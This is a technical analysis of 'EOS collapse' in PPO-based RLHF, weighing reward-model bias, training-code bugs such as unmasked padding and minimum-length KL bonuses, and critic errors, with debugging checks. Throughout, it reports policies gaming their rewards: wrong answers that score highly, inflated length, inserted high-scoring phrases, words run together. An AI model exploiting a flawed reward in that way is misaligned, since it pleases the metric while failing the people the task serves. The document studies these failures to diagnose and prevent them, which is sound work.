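These cases show that a reward can favour text with almost no content and that a policy can find such text, but not that a preference reward model favours a lone EOS. A judge gives a verdict on correctness and may default to "yes" when there is nothing to assess. A preference reward model is trained to rank answers, so it might score a missing answer as an extremely bad one.

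The best evidence on how preference-style reward models handle unfamiliar text under PPO comes from an arithmetic game. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model to combine three or four numbers into a target such as 24. A correct solution earned a reward of 1, a well-formed but wrong one 0.1 and anything else 0. When PPO used these true rewards, accuracy kept improving. With a reward model trained on the supervised model's answers, accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, because the policy had moved to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. One such answer reached 22 instead of 24 and still scored 3.28, while correct solutions in the same sample scored 6.03 and 8.92. The policy exploited the reward model's errors by writing wrong solutions, and the published samples contain no empty answers.

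### The objection from length

Preference reward models usually give longer answers higher scores, whereas this explanation requires the reward to favour ending at once. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

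Length accounted for most of PPO's gains on two of these datasets. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT disappeared. They also trained a WebGPT policy with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens, and it beat the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The reward models had exaggerated a much milder bias in the underlying preferences, where the longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the pairs.

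Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, read the answers from their unmodified PPO runs and found three recurring patterns of reward model exploitation. The policy inserted high-scoring phrases into incoherent text, wrote at excessive length, or stayed on the topic without answering the question. Empty answers were not among the patterns. The main experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.005, which puts the threshold of 13.8β at only 0.07, so the penalty would have done almost nothing to stop a policy from moving to empty answers if these had scored best. Average answer length instead rose from 899 to 2,008 on their benchmark.

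A defender of the reward explanation can reply that these correlations come from texts of dozens or hundreds of tokens, and that the trend need not continue down to an empty answer. The results for judges support this, because a blank space received scores that no sensible trend would predict. The absence of empty answers from the catalogue is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a policy that never opened with EOS could not have discovered a high reward for doing so.

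Some reward models don't favour length. Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. They suggest that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often harmless. A safety-focused reward is therefore the most promising place to look for EOS collapse. PPO with this reward model didn't lengthen the answers, and the outputs eventually "started to look strange", but the paper doesn't mention empty ones.

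Some reward models give only negative scores. Another reply is that a policy might therefore end early, but this holds only if an empty answer does not receive the reward model's score, for instance because the code records a 0 for it. Otherwise, the reward model scores each answer once, whether it has one token or 100, so the penalty does not build up with each token and stopping early does not avoid it.

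The available runs are consistent with the arithmetic. On WebGPT, the supervised model's answers scored −0.45 on average, and PPO still more than doubled their length. Fu and colleagues tested a transformed reward that is always negative because it is the logarithm of a probability. After one pass through the data, the average length was 1,556, compared with 899 for the supervised model. Their test isn't perfectly clean, because they used a discount of 0.999. A score of −1 then counts as only −0.74 if 300 tokens come first, which gave the policy a small incentive to delay. They also penalised long responses, which worked in the other direction.

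A developer can test this view on a collapsed run by having the reward model score each prompt followed directly by EOS, which takes one pass per prompt. If these empty answers score above the best of the supervised model's answers by more than the threshold, the reward alone is enough to explain the collapse. If they score below the average answer, the reward model is not the cause, and the collapse must come from the penalties, the code or the critic.

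### Fixes that change the reward

Li and colleagues removed the bias of summed log-probabilities by subtracting a baseline. Their reward for a token is its log-probability under the supervised model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through supervised training. A token that both models find equally likely gets a reward of 0, so extra tokens no longer lower the total by default. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.8% to 60.6% for the Llama model and from 44.5% to 61.0% for the Mistral model. Cheng and colleagues also used a baseline for each token to counter answers with very few steps. In preference training, the KL penalty is already a difference of this kind. Subtracting a constant from the final score wouldn't help, because it lowers the scores of empty and full answers equally.

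To compensate for the KL penalty, Ye and colleagues added a length reward of $-C/|o|$, where $|o|$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is a positive constant. With $C = 1$, an empty answer gets −1, a 10-token answer −0.1 and a 100-token answer −0.01, so the term mostly penalises extremely short answers. It made up 20% of the reward, and correctness the other 80%. When PPO trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, its answers grew longer with the term but not without it. The answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model grew longer even without the term, despite the KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty often pushes only weakly towards short answers. In many cases the models learned to increase the length reward by repeating themselves. Adding such a term to a preference reward model that already favours length would make that problem worse.

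A more direct remedy is to train the reward model on empty answers labelled as bad. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled these nearly empty answers as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. On the multi-subject questions, the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted none of the ten contentless strings, although none of them had appeared in its training. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted them at most 0.2% of the time, but on a second benchmark it still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. The smaller judge's verdicts still agreed closely with those of human graders.

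Singhal and colleagues got a similar benefit for preference reward models by adding artificial pairs, in which a real answer to the prompt was ranked above an answer to a different prompt. With 25% more data, the correlation between length and score on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and the reward model's accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. Pairs in which a real answer is ranked above an empty one would be even easier to make. Neither group tested them, but with such pairs the loss would at least constrain the score of an empty answer.

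A floor score requires no retraining. Zhang and colleagues gave an answer a score of −40 if any of its tokens fell outside the supervised model's most likely choices, meaning the smallest set of tokens that together had 95% of the probability. An opening EOS with a probability of one in a million would almost always fail this test. Without this rule or a KL penalty, accuracy in the puzzle quickly dropped to zero, whereas the run whose settings include the rule improved for 2,500 steps before it declined. A developer could also assign a low score to any answer that consists of EOS alone. This would be the opposite of the missing-EOS penalty, which applies to answers that never end and so doesn't deter empty ones. The run that Zhao and colleagues describe suggests that this narrower rule may not be enough, since a policy that can't gain from an empty answer may settle on a one-word answer instead.

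The last option is to raise β, so that an empty answer needs a larger lead in reward. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but improved the quality of the answers, as judged by another language model. In the arithmetic puzzle, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found no useful setting, because a strong penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weak one let its accuracy fall. When Singhal and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, the average WebGPT answer after PPO fell from 230 tokens to 120. This was still slightly above the supervised model's average of 100, as expected if the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If a larger penalty on each token mainly encouraged early stopping, the answers could have become shorter than that average.

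## The view that the training code creates a false incentive

On this view, the reward model may rank answers sensibly, but the code turns its scores into rewards that favour ending the response immediately. This would explain why a policy converges on EOS rather than some other token. Most training code treats EOS as a special case: the sampler can block it, it often doubles as the padding token, and the scoring rules check for it. A mistake in any of these places affects the incentive to stop much more than the choice between ordinary words.

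### A minimum length that blocks EOS

Text-generation software usually offers a minimum length, and the sampler cannot pick EOS until the answer is that long. This interferes with the KL penalty. Lambert explains that the log ratio averages out to the true divergence when the tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution. A sampler that excludes EOS draws from a different distribution, but the code still computes each token's log-probability as if EOS had been available.

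Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives to EOS at some point before the minimum, and $q$ the probability that the reference model gives it there. The average log ratio of the sampled tokens is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = \sum_a \mu(a)\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $\mu$ is the policy's distribution without EOS, scaled up so that the other probabilities add up to 1, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. The sum is a true divergence and can't be negative. The last term is negative whenever the policy gives EOS a higher probability than the reference model does.

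Suppose the policy gives EOS a probability of 99% at every position, the reference model gives it one in a million, and the two agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The policy then gives each sampled token a hundredth of the probability that the reference model does, so the token's log ratio is −4.6. Over 20 forced tokens the estimated KL is −92, and at β = 0.05 the penalty becomes a bonus of 4.6. That is more than twice the standard deviation of scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models. The bonus has no upper limit, and it doubles to 9.2 if the probability of EOS rises to 99.99%.

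The text would look normal during training, because the sampler can't pick EOS before the minimum length and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Almost every answer would end as soon as it reached that minimum. If the developer then removed the minimum, 99% of the answers would be empty. The collapse would seem sudden, even though the policy had been moving towards it for many batches. The warning signs are a negative KL and answer lengths that cluster at the minimum.

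Hugging Face describes this exploit in its training FAQ for the TRL library and argues that a policy may find such a bug much easier to exploit than the actual reward. The forum post *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* quotes an older version of the FAQ, in which the policy can give EOS a very high probability and all other tokens very low ones. The later version reverses these probabilities. The older version matches the formula. If the policy lowers EOS to 0 where the reference model gives it 2%, the last term is +0.02, which is a small penalty, not a bonus.

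### Whether PPO would find the exploit

Neither version of the FAQ reports an experiment in which a policy learned to do this, and the update rule gives reason to doubt that PPO would teach it. Before the minimum, the batch contains no EOS tokens for PPO to reinforce. The probability of EOS changes there only because probabilities must add up to 1, so EOS and the other unsampled tokens become less likely when PPO raises the probability of the sampled token and more likely when PPO lowers it.

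A small update on a token with advantage $A$ changes the logit of EOS (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to $-pA$. The average change is therefore proportional to $-p$ times the average advantage. An accurate critic makes the average advantage 0, so these updates don't systematically raise or lower the EOS logit.

PPO's updates don't lead towards the exploit, even though it would earn a higher reward, because PPO treats each reward as a fixed number once the answer exists. The KL term depends on the policy's own probabilities, so a full derivative of the expected reward would include the effect of changing them. Under ordinary sampling this extra part averages to 0, so leaving it out does no harm. When EOS is blocked, it averages to $+\beta p$ for the logit of EOS, which would push the policy towards the exploit if PPO included it.

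The probability of EOS could still rise for other reasons. If the critic's predictions are too high, the average advantage is negative and EOS becomes more likely, but the effect is negligible while $p$ is one in a million. A more plausible cause is the use of EOS at the end of answers. Once an answer reaches the minimum length, the sampler can pick EOS, and PPO reinforces it if the finished answer scores well. Because the same weights produce the probabilities at every position, this may also make EOS more likely as the first token. PPO would normally correct this when an empty answer got a low score, but a minimum length prevents the policy from producing empty answers in training.

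The false bonus would partly oppose such a rise. When the bonus first appears, rewards exceed the critic's predictions, so the advantages are positive and PPO lowers the probability of EOS until the critic learns to predict the bonus. TRL also offers k3, an estimate of the divergence that is never negative. It equals $e^{-x} - 1 + x$ for a log ratio of $x$, so a token with a log ratio of −4.6 counts as about +94. Using k3 removes the bonus, but the sudden penalty would push rewards below the critic's predictions and make the advantages negative, which raises the probability of EOS further. Huang and colleagues subtract the batch average from the advantages, which would weaken both effects.

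*Unstable PPO training* describes a run with a KL of −5,529.82, which shows that a KL penalty can turn into a huge bonus. A minimum length is an unlikely cause, because at −4.6 per token the exploit would need about 1,200 forced tokens to produce that value. The run also had enormous probability ratios, whereas a rise in the probability of EOS would lower the ratios of the sampled tokens.

### Top-k sampling and dropout

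Top-k sampling restricts each choice to the $k$ most probable tokens, and it can create a false bonus in the same way. The FAQ describes a policy that spreads its probability more evenly than the reference model, so its top tokens become less probable but the sampler still selects them. If the policy gives its top tokens a total of 50% and the reference model gives them 95%, with the same proportions among them, each sampled token has a log ratio of −0.64. At β = 0.05 this is a bonus of 0.03 per token, or 1.3 for a 40-token answer. The bonus grows with every token, so it rewards long answers, whereas EOS collapse would require a reward for short ones. A sampling temperature other than 1 also distorts the estimate unless the code applies the same temperature when it computes the log-probabilities.

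During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network at each pass, so the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. Huang and colleagues turn it off in all three stages because it makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's probability ratios away from 1 before any update has taken place. A random difference of 0.2 in the log-probability gives a ratio of 1.22, which is outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO discards some useful updates because of noise alone. This noise can destabilise a run, but it has no obvious bias towards EOS, so dropout could at most contribute to a collapse that has another main cause.

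### When EOS doubles as the padding token

Many language models have no padding token, so developers often use EOS for padding. Hugging Face's FAQ recommends this for PPO, while Huang and colleagues advise against it and add a separate padding token. The risk differs between supervised fine-tuning and PPO.

In supervised fine-tuning, the code normally leaves padding out of the loss, as Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* does. If it recognises padding by its token number, it also leaves out the real EOS at the end of each demonstration, so the model gets no training in when to stop. The forum post *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation* describes this outcome in a small GPT-2 model, which always ran to the length limit even though the training texts contained EOS tokens and the loss kept falling. A user with the same problem traced it to the component that assembles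 the batches, which excludes every padding token from the loss.

The mistake doesn't always have this effect. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 pointed out that one published training recipe reuses EOS in this way, but the resulting model seemed to end its turns correctly. The model may have learned to use EOS in earlier training, although the post doesn't establish this. Endless answers can also have another cause. The TRL developer vwxyzjn found supervised models that never stopped because the data preparation code had not added an EOS token to the examples.

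These errors produce a model that never stops, while EOS collapse produces one that stops at once, so they don't explain the collapse directly. They matter because they lead developers to penalise answers without an EOS token, and because PPO then starts from a model that hasn't learned where an answer should end.

Errors in the PPO stage can have a more direct effect. Suppose the answers average 30 tokens, the limit is 53, and the code fails to exclude the padding. About 43% of the positions in a batch are then padding, and if EOS fills them, PPO treats them as EOS tokens that the model generated after earlier ones. Whether PPO reinforces them depends on the critic. If the critic predicts −3 at such a position and no reward is left to come, the total advantage is 3, and PPO makes EOS more likely there. As answers get shorter, the share of EOS tokens grows, up to 100% for empty answers. It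 isn't clear, however, that making EOS more likely after another EOS would also make it more likely as the first token, which follows a question or a Reddit post.

Reusing EOS as the padding token can also make the code read the score at the wrong position. Huang and colleagues find the end of an answer by locating the first padding token and stepping back one position. With a separate padding token, this lands on the EOS. If the padding token is EOS, the search stops at the answer's own EOS, and stepping back lands on the last word. In the small-model summary described earlier, this would change the score from 0.65 to 0.24. For an empty answer, the position before EOS is the last token of the prompt, so the reward would be the reward model's output for the prompt alone. Reward-model training doesn't constrain that output, and if it were high, PPO would reinforce empty answers.

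Padding can cause the most trouble when it stays in the KL penalty, a case that the older FAQ text lists and the later one omits. The policy then gets a bonus at every padding position where it gives the padding token a lower probability than the reference model does. Suppose its probability is a tenth of the reference model's, a log ratio of −2.3. At β = 0.05 and a limit of 53 tokens, a 30-token answer has 23 padding positions and gets a bonus of 2.6, while an empty answer has 52 and gets 6.0. The difference of about 3.3 is enough to outweigh a large difference in the reward model's scores.

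PPO could learn to exploit unmasked padding much more easily than the minimum length. The policy samples the early EOS token, which gets a positive advantage because it leads to more padding and a higher reward. This makes unmasked padding the most plausible cause of EOS collapse among the coding errors. But if the padding token's probability drifts higher under the policy than under the reference model, the same error penalises short answers.

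A safer design records where each answer ends instead of inferring it from the padding token. NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL* describes a library that puts all padding on the right and stores the number of real tokens in each sequence. The code can then exclude everything after the last real token, whichever token is used as padding.

### How the summarisation study handled stopping

The 2024 summarisation study by Huang and colleagues gives the most complete published account of these details. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. Supervised fine-tuning made one pass through 116,722 human summaries, and reward model training made one pass through 92,858 comparisons. PPO ran for a million episodes, or more than eight passes through the posts, with four rounds of updates on each batch. All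 three stages used a learning rate of 0.000003.

Their code sets no minimum length, so the policy can emit EOS at any position. A policy that favoured EOS at the start would produce visibly empty summaries.

The larger models trained well. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the runs with the smallest model failed, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. These policies ran words together without spaces, which earned a higher total reward despite the large KL penalty. PPO could still exploit the reward when padding and stopping were handled carefully, but the failures Huang and colleagues describe were not empty answers.

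One optional step in the code, reward whitening, did shorten the summaries, and the judge preferred them less often than summaries from runs without it. Whitening rescales the rewards in a batch by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation and adding the mean back. Among summaries of similar length, runs with and without whitening performed about equally well.

Huang and colleagues don't explain the effect, but arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose every answer has 30 tokens and a score of 2, the KL penalties are negligible, and the code excludes padding. The batch then contains 29 rewards of 0 for each reward of 2, so the mean is 0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.36. After whitening, the final reward is 5.45 and each 0 becomes −0.12. Each additional token now reduces the total reward, which it didn't do before whitening.

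Under these conditions, an occasional empty answer would need a score of only 0.76 to earn the same total as the 30-token answer with a score of 2. The bias weakens as answers get shorter, with the required score rising to 1.28 when the typical answer has ten tokens and 1.92 when it has three. Whitening could therefore start a decline in length but would have little effect near the end of a collapse. The effect also depends on the average reward being positive. If every answer scored −2, whitening would turn each 0 into +0.12 and reward longer answers.

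### How the missing-EOS penalty favours early endings

Besides giving unfinished answers a defined reward, the missing-EOS penalty encourages the policy to finish within the limit, as Huang and colleagues explain.

Developers have chosen very different penalties. Huang and colleagues used −1, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by the Tulu team at the Allen Institute for AI, used −10. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried penalties of 5, 10, 20 and 40.

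A score of −1 for an unfinished answer can be too mild. On two of the Reddit posts that Huang and colleagues show, the supervised model's finished summaries scored −3.42 and −3.99, so the policy would have scored higher by writing until it hit the limit. Hugging Face's PPO Trainer now subtracts the penalty from the reward model's score instead of replacing the score, so the policy can no longer avoid a low score by failing to finish. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished answer that scores −6.72, as one continuation from an untrained Pythia model did, gets −7.72.

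An empty answer contains an EOS token, so it never incurs the penalty. A longer answer may hit the length limit before it finishes. Suppose a finished answer scores 1, an empty one scores −2, and an unfinished one scores a fixed $-P$. If $h$ is the chance that an attempt hits the limit, the average reward for writing is $1 - h(1+P)$. The empty answer earns more once $h$ exceeds $3/(1+P)$.

| Missing-EOS penalty | Share of unfinished answers above which an empty answer earns more than writing |
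|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |

These figures ignore the KL penalty and compare an empty answer with the policy's current way of writing. The policy could do better than either by finishing its answers on time. The penalty for unfinished answers can therefore make empty answers, though not optimal, better than average, which is enough for PPO to reinforce them when they occur. A policy with ordinary supervised training almost never samples an empty answer, so the penalty is more likely to shorten its answers by a sentence or two.

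The danger is greater if an error in supervised fine-tuning has left a model that rarely ends its answers. Nearly every answer then hits the length limit, and with a penalty of 10 the critic soon predicts about −10. An empty answer with a score of −2 therefore has an advantage of 8. Empty answers may also make up a larger share of finished answers. If the model emits EOS with the same tiny probability at every position, about one in 53 finished answers is empty. PPO would strongly reinforce all finished answers, since almost any score is better than −10.

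However, the penalty alone would not cause a full collapse. Suppose PPO raises the chance of EOS equally at every position until it reaches 5%. About 93% of answers would end before the limit, and 5% would be empty. At 10%, fewer than one answer in 200 would be unfinished, so the penalty would have almost no further effect. Whether the policy then learns to end in sensible places or moves towards empty answers depends on the reward model's scores. A large penalty could produce a noticeable share of empty answers early in training, but a full collapse would also require a faulty critic or a reward model that gives empty answers higher scores.

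### PPO's results in Direct Advantage Regression

He and colleagues offer the closest published look at PPO under large missing-EOS penalties. They used PPO as a baseline for their method, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR), which has no critic and trains the policy to imitate its better answers. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and a 72-billion-parameter version scored its answers.

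They compared combinations of the four penalties and four learning rates on a helpfulness dataset. A penalty of 10 and a learning rate of 0.000003 worked best. The table compares PPO with DAR and with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic. The measure was how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each method's answers to the reference model's.

| Task | PPO win rate | RLOO win rate | DAR win rate | PPO length (characters) | RLOO length (characters) | DAR length (characters) |
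|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 66% | 80% | 98% | 146 | 162 | 250 |
| Helpfulness | 73% | 88% | 93% | 185 | 379 | 362 |
| Harmlessness | 82% | 85% | 86% | 29 | 49 | 51 |

PPO had the lowest win rate of these methods on every task and the shortest answers of all the methods tested. On harmlessness, its answers averaged 29 characters, or about five words. The other methods that trained on freshly sampled answers also produced short answers on this task, averaging 43 to 51 characters, which fits the earlier suggestion that safety rewards favour short replies. PPO's answers still beat the reference model's in most comparisons, so this was not EOS collapse.

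He and colleagues attribute PPO's sensitivity to its settings partly to the need for a missing-EOS penalty. The short answers are consistent with pressure from the penalty but don't prove it, because the grid contained no run without the penalty and the length comparison covers only each method's best checkpoint. Unlike the other methods, PPO also had a critic, which shared most of its network with the policy. He and colleagues suggest that a separate critic might improve the results. They also describe a bias towards longer responses in PPO's search for reward, which is hard to reconcile with the lengths in the table.

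Developers could test this directly by training the same model separately with penalties of 0, 1, 10 and 40 and counting the empty answers in each batch. They should also test a supervised model that never learned to stop, where, according to the arithmetic, the penalty would do the most damage. If the share of empty answers didn't rise with the penalty in either case, they could rule out the penalty as a cause.

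### Current defaults and ways to check the code

Several of the stopping rules that Huang and colleagues used are off by default in Hugging Face's PPO Trainer. The missing-EOS penalty has no default value, and the code applies no stop token unless the user sets one. Reward whitening is also off by default. Hugging Face recommends turning the penalty on, and its test run on the Reddit task used a penalty of 1 and EOS as the stop token instead of the defaults. The 1-billion-parameter model from that run won 64.7% of its comparisons, against 33.0% for the supervised model.

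The FAQ recommends generating text without a minimum length, a top-k limit or any other restriction on which tokens the sampler may choose. A developer who needs a minimum length should also remove EOS from both models' distributions when computing log-probabilities before the minimum. This removes the term $\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ and therefore the false bonus. The policy still isn't trained to avoid an early EOS, so during training the developer should also test it without the minimum.

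DAPO, a newer relative of PPO without a critic, handles unfinished answers differently. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists one DAPO setting that excludes answers that hit the length limit from the update, and another, called soft overlong punishment, that gradually lowers the reward as an answer approaches the limit. Excluding unfinished answers removes the large negative reward that an empty answer would avoid, but that negative reward also teaches the policy to finish. The gradual penalty still teaches this and affects only answers that are already long, so a policy can avoid it by cutting a few sentences.

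Two quick checks can catch many of the errors described here. The first is to run PPO with a learning rate of 0, which keeps the policy identical to the reference model. Every log ratio should then be 0 and every probability ratio 1, apart from rounding. This check would reveal dropout immediately, but not a minimum length or unmasked padding, because their false bonuses appear only after the two models have diverged.

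In the other check, the developer creates that difference on purpose by adding a constant to the policy's logit for EOS, then generates a batch with the usual settings and compares the KL term with its value before the change. With correct code, the average KL penalty should rise from 0. If it turns negative, the code is rewarding the policy for favouring EOS. The developer can repeat the test by lowering the logit for the padding token instead, which should hardly change the KL term.

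## The view that the critic and the updates push the policy there

A policy can move towards EOS even when the reward model and the training code work as intended. Advantages compare rewards with the critic's predictions, so large critic errors can make a bad choice look good. The size and number of the updates then determine how far the policy moves before the critic improves. Experiments, mostly in mathematical reasoning, support this explanation well for answers that become shorter. Extending it to EOS collapse is an inference.

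### A critic that starts out too pessimistic

Huang and colleagues argue that starting the critic as a copy of the reward model improves the first policy updates. However, the reward model's output is usually negative halfway through a good summary, where the critic should predict a high score because a good ending is likely. In the small-model summary mentioned earlier, the output started at −4.87 and was still −3.93 three tokens before the end.

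Suppose the critic predicts −5 at every point before the end, and a full 30-token answer scores 0.65. The policy occasionally emits EOS as its first token, and this empty answer scores −3. That EOS gets its reward immediately, so its advantage is −3 − (−5) = 2. The first word of the full answer gets no immediate reward, and the critic predicts −5 again after it, so its residual is 0. The only large residual is the 5.65 at the end of the answer. With λ = 0.95, this adds only 5.65 × 0.95²⁹ = 1.28 to the first word's advantage.

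Both advantages are positive, but the empty answer has the larger one. PPO's average update favours the choice with the larger advantage, so it would make EOS more likely here, although the empty answer scores 3.65 less than the full one. More generally, let the critic predict $v$ everywhere, and let a full answer of $T$ tokens score $R$. Leaving out the KL penalty, an immediate EOS has the larger advantage when the empty answer's score $R_0$ satisfies

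$$R_0 > v + \lambda^{T-1}(R - v)$$

The table shows the result for $v = -5$, $R = 0.65$ and λ = 0.95.

| Length of the full answer | Weight of the final residual at the first token | Score above which EOS has the larger advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.63 | −1.44 |
| 30 tokens | 0.23 | −3.72 |
| 53 tokens | 0.07 | −4.61 |
| 201 tokens | 0.00004 | −5.00 |

At λ = 1 the weight is always 1, and an empty answer would have to score above 0.65, which means it would have to be better than the full one. The distortion therefore requires both a prediction that is too low and a λ below 1. A prediction that is too high has the opposite effect. If the critic predicted 5, the empty answer's advantage would be −8 and the first word's would be about −1, so PPO would favour continuing the answer.

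The same arithmetic applies to an EOS after the first sentence, which a policy samples far more often than an EOS at the start. A developer can check for the problem before training by comparing the critic's predictions for a set of prompts with the average reward of the policy's answers.

### How slowly the critic corrects itself

A λ below 1 also slows the critic's learning, because each new target is the old prediction plus the advantage. In the 30-token example, the target at the first position is −5 + 1.28 = −3.72, although the answer earned 0.65. Positions near the end get almost the full correction, which spreads to earlier positions over later batches.

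The critic's error shrinks quickly when answers are short. If the critic fitted its targets perfectly after every batch, 77% of the error at the first position of a 30-token answer would remain after one batch, 43% after two and 5% after four. For a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, halving that error would take about 250 batches.

Real critics don't fit their targets perfectly. Huang and colleagues' code also clips the critic's updates, so each prediction can move only about 0.2 per batch. Closing a gap of 5.65 would then take about 28 batches, unless updates on other answers move the prediction further.

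Some errors also persist throughout training. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and estimated the true value of unfinished answers by completing each one many times. These values changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. One reason is that the critic's loss penalises differences between positions in the same answer. Another is that neighbouring positions differ by only one token, so they are almost identical as training examples. *TPPO* (2026) also found that PPO critics fail to track how the value changes along an answer.

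A flat critic, which predicts the same value everywhere, favours EOS only if that value is too low. If the value matches the average reward, an empty answer with a below-average reward still gets a negative advantage.

A critic can also be biased by an answer's length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) subtracts a length-dependent offset from a frozen critic's final prediction and uses the result as the reward. Without this correction, the policy could exploit the bias, which might favour either longer or shorter answers.

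### Value-Calibrated PPO

The main experimental evidence comes from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, by Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a few dozen examples of long reasoning, then trained it on competition mathematics. A program checked only the final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The KL coefficient was 0.

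This design rules out most of the reward explanation. The checker did not grade the reasoning, so it had no evident bias toward short answers, and no KL penalty built up with length. The answers still became much shorter, though Yuan and colleagues report no empty ones.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to two errors in the critic. The first exists before training, because the critic starts as a copy of a reward model that gives lower scores to less complete text. Its predictions therefore rise along an answer, and every rise adds a positive residual. They plotted the advantages by position and found a stronger upward bias for earlier tokens. They conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and so writes less.

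That last step is incomplete because a token competes with the alternatives at its own position, not with tokens elsewhere in the answer. The comparison in the previous example may fill this gap, since an early EOS gets the full benefit of a prediction that is too low, while another word at the same position gets only part of it.

The second error arises during training. At λ = 0.95, the reward at the end of a long answer hardly affects the critic's targets near the start, so the critic can't learn to predict that reward from early tokens.

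Value-Calibrated PPO addresses each error separately. Before PPO starts, the developer freezes the policy, generates answers with it and trains the critic on the rewards for those answers. The critic's targets use λ = 1, which makes them the sum of the later rewards, while the policy updates use a λ below 1 to reduce noise. After the pretraining, Yuan and colleagues no longer saw a collapse in length.

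They compared several settings on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Critic pretraining | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| Yes | 1 | 0.90 | 34.3% |
| Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

The gain over ordinary PPO is large, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two remedies. Yuan and colleagues also list a run without separate λ values, which solved 29.4% of the problems. Its scores on this and two other measures match the last row, so it probably used λ = 1 for both models. They report no results for pretraining with λ = 0.95 throughout, or for separate λ values without pretraining. The strongest evidence that the critic's starting point matters is therefore the recovery in length after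 pretraining.

The amount of pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of PPO, the model solved 20.6% of the problems with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted after 100 steps of pretraining. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, Value-Calibrated PPO reached 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids both errors, but *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that PPO generally does better when batches are small.

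*VAPO* (2025) adopts both remedies and gives the same explanation for the collapse in length. It credits this finding to Yuan and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

Using λ = 1 for the policy as well can destabilise training. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained with PPO at λ = 1 on four Olympiad problems. From about step 100, the returns grew exponentially until they overflowed, while the actual reward stayed at −0.5. On four easier problems, answers shortened far more slowly than in runs with λ below 1, which achieved a similar reduction in about 40 steps. This fits the argument that a lower λ favours early endings, but the evidence is weak because the two sets of runs used different problems.

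### Preference training with the same starting point

The summarisation runs of Huang and colleagues suggest that copying the critic from the reward model is not enough to cause EOS collapse. They started with such a critic and used λ = 0.95, but their PPO models generally wrote longer summaries than the supervised model did, and they report no empty ones.

If the critic takes 28 batches to recover and the chance of an opening EOS rises by 20% in each, a chance of one in a million would grow to only one in 6,000. Even that growth requires the policy to sample an empty answer, and at the original rate there is a 99% chance that the 14,336 answers in those batches contain none. The critic's initial error therefore can't plausibly turn a healthy summarisation model into one that always opens with EOS. It could make the model end its answer a sentence early, at a point where EOS is already common.

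*Unpacking DPO and PPO* also started the critic from the reward model and describes the resulting training as stable. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the paper's advantage formula subtracts the critic's prediction from the full reward that followed. That is the λ = 1 case, where the distortion disappears.

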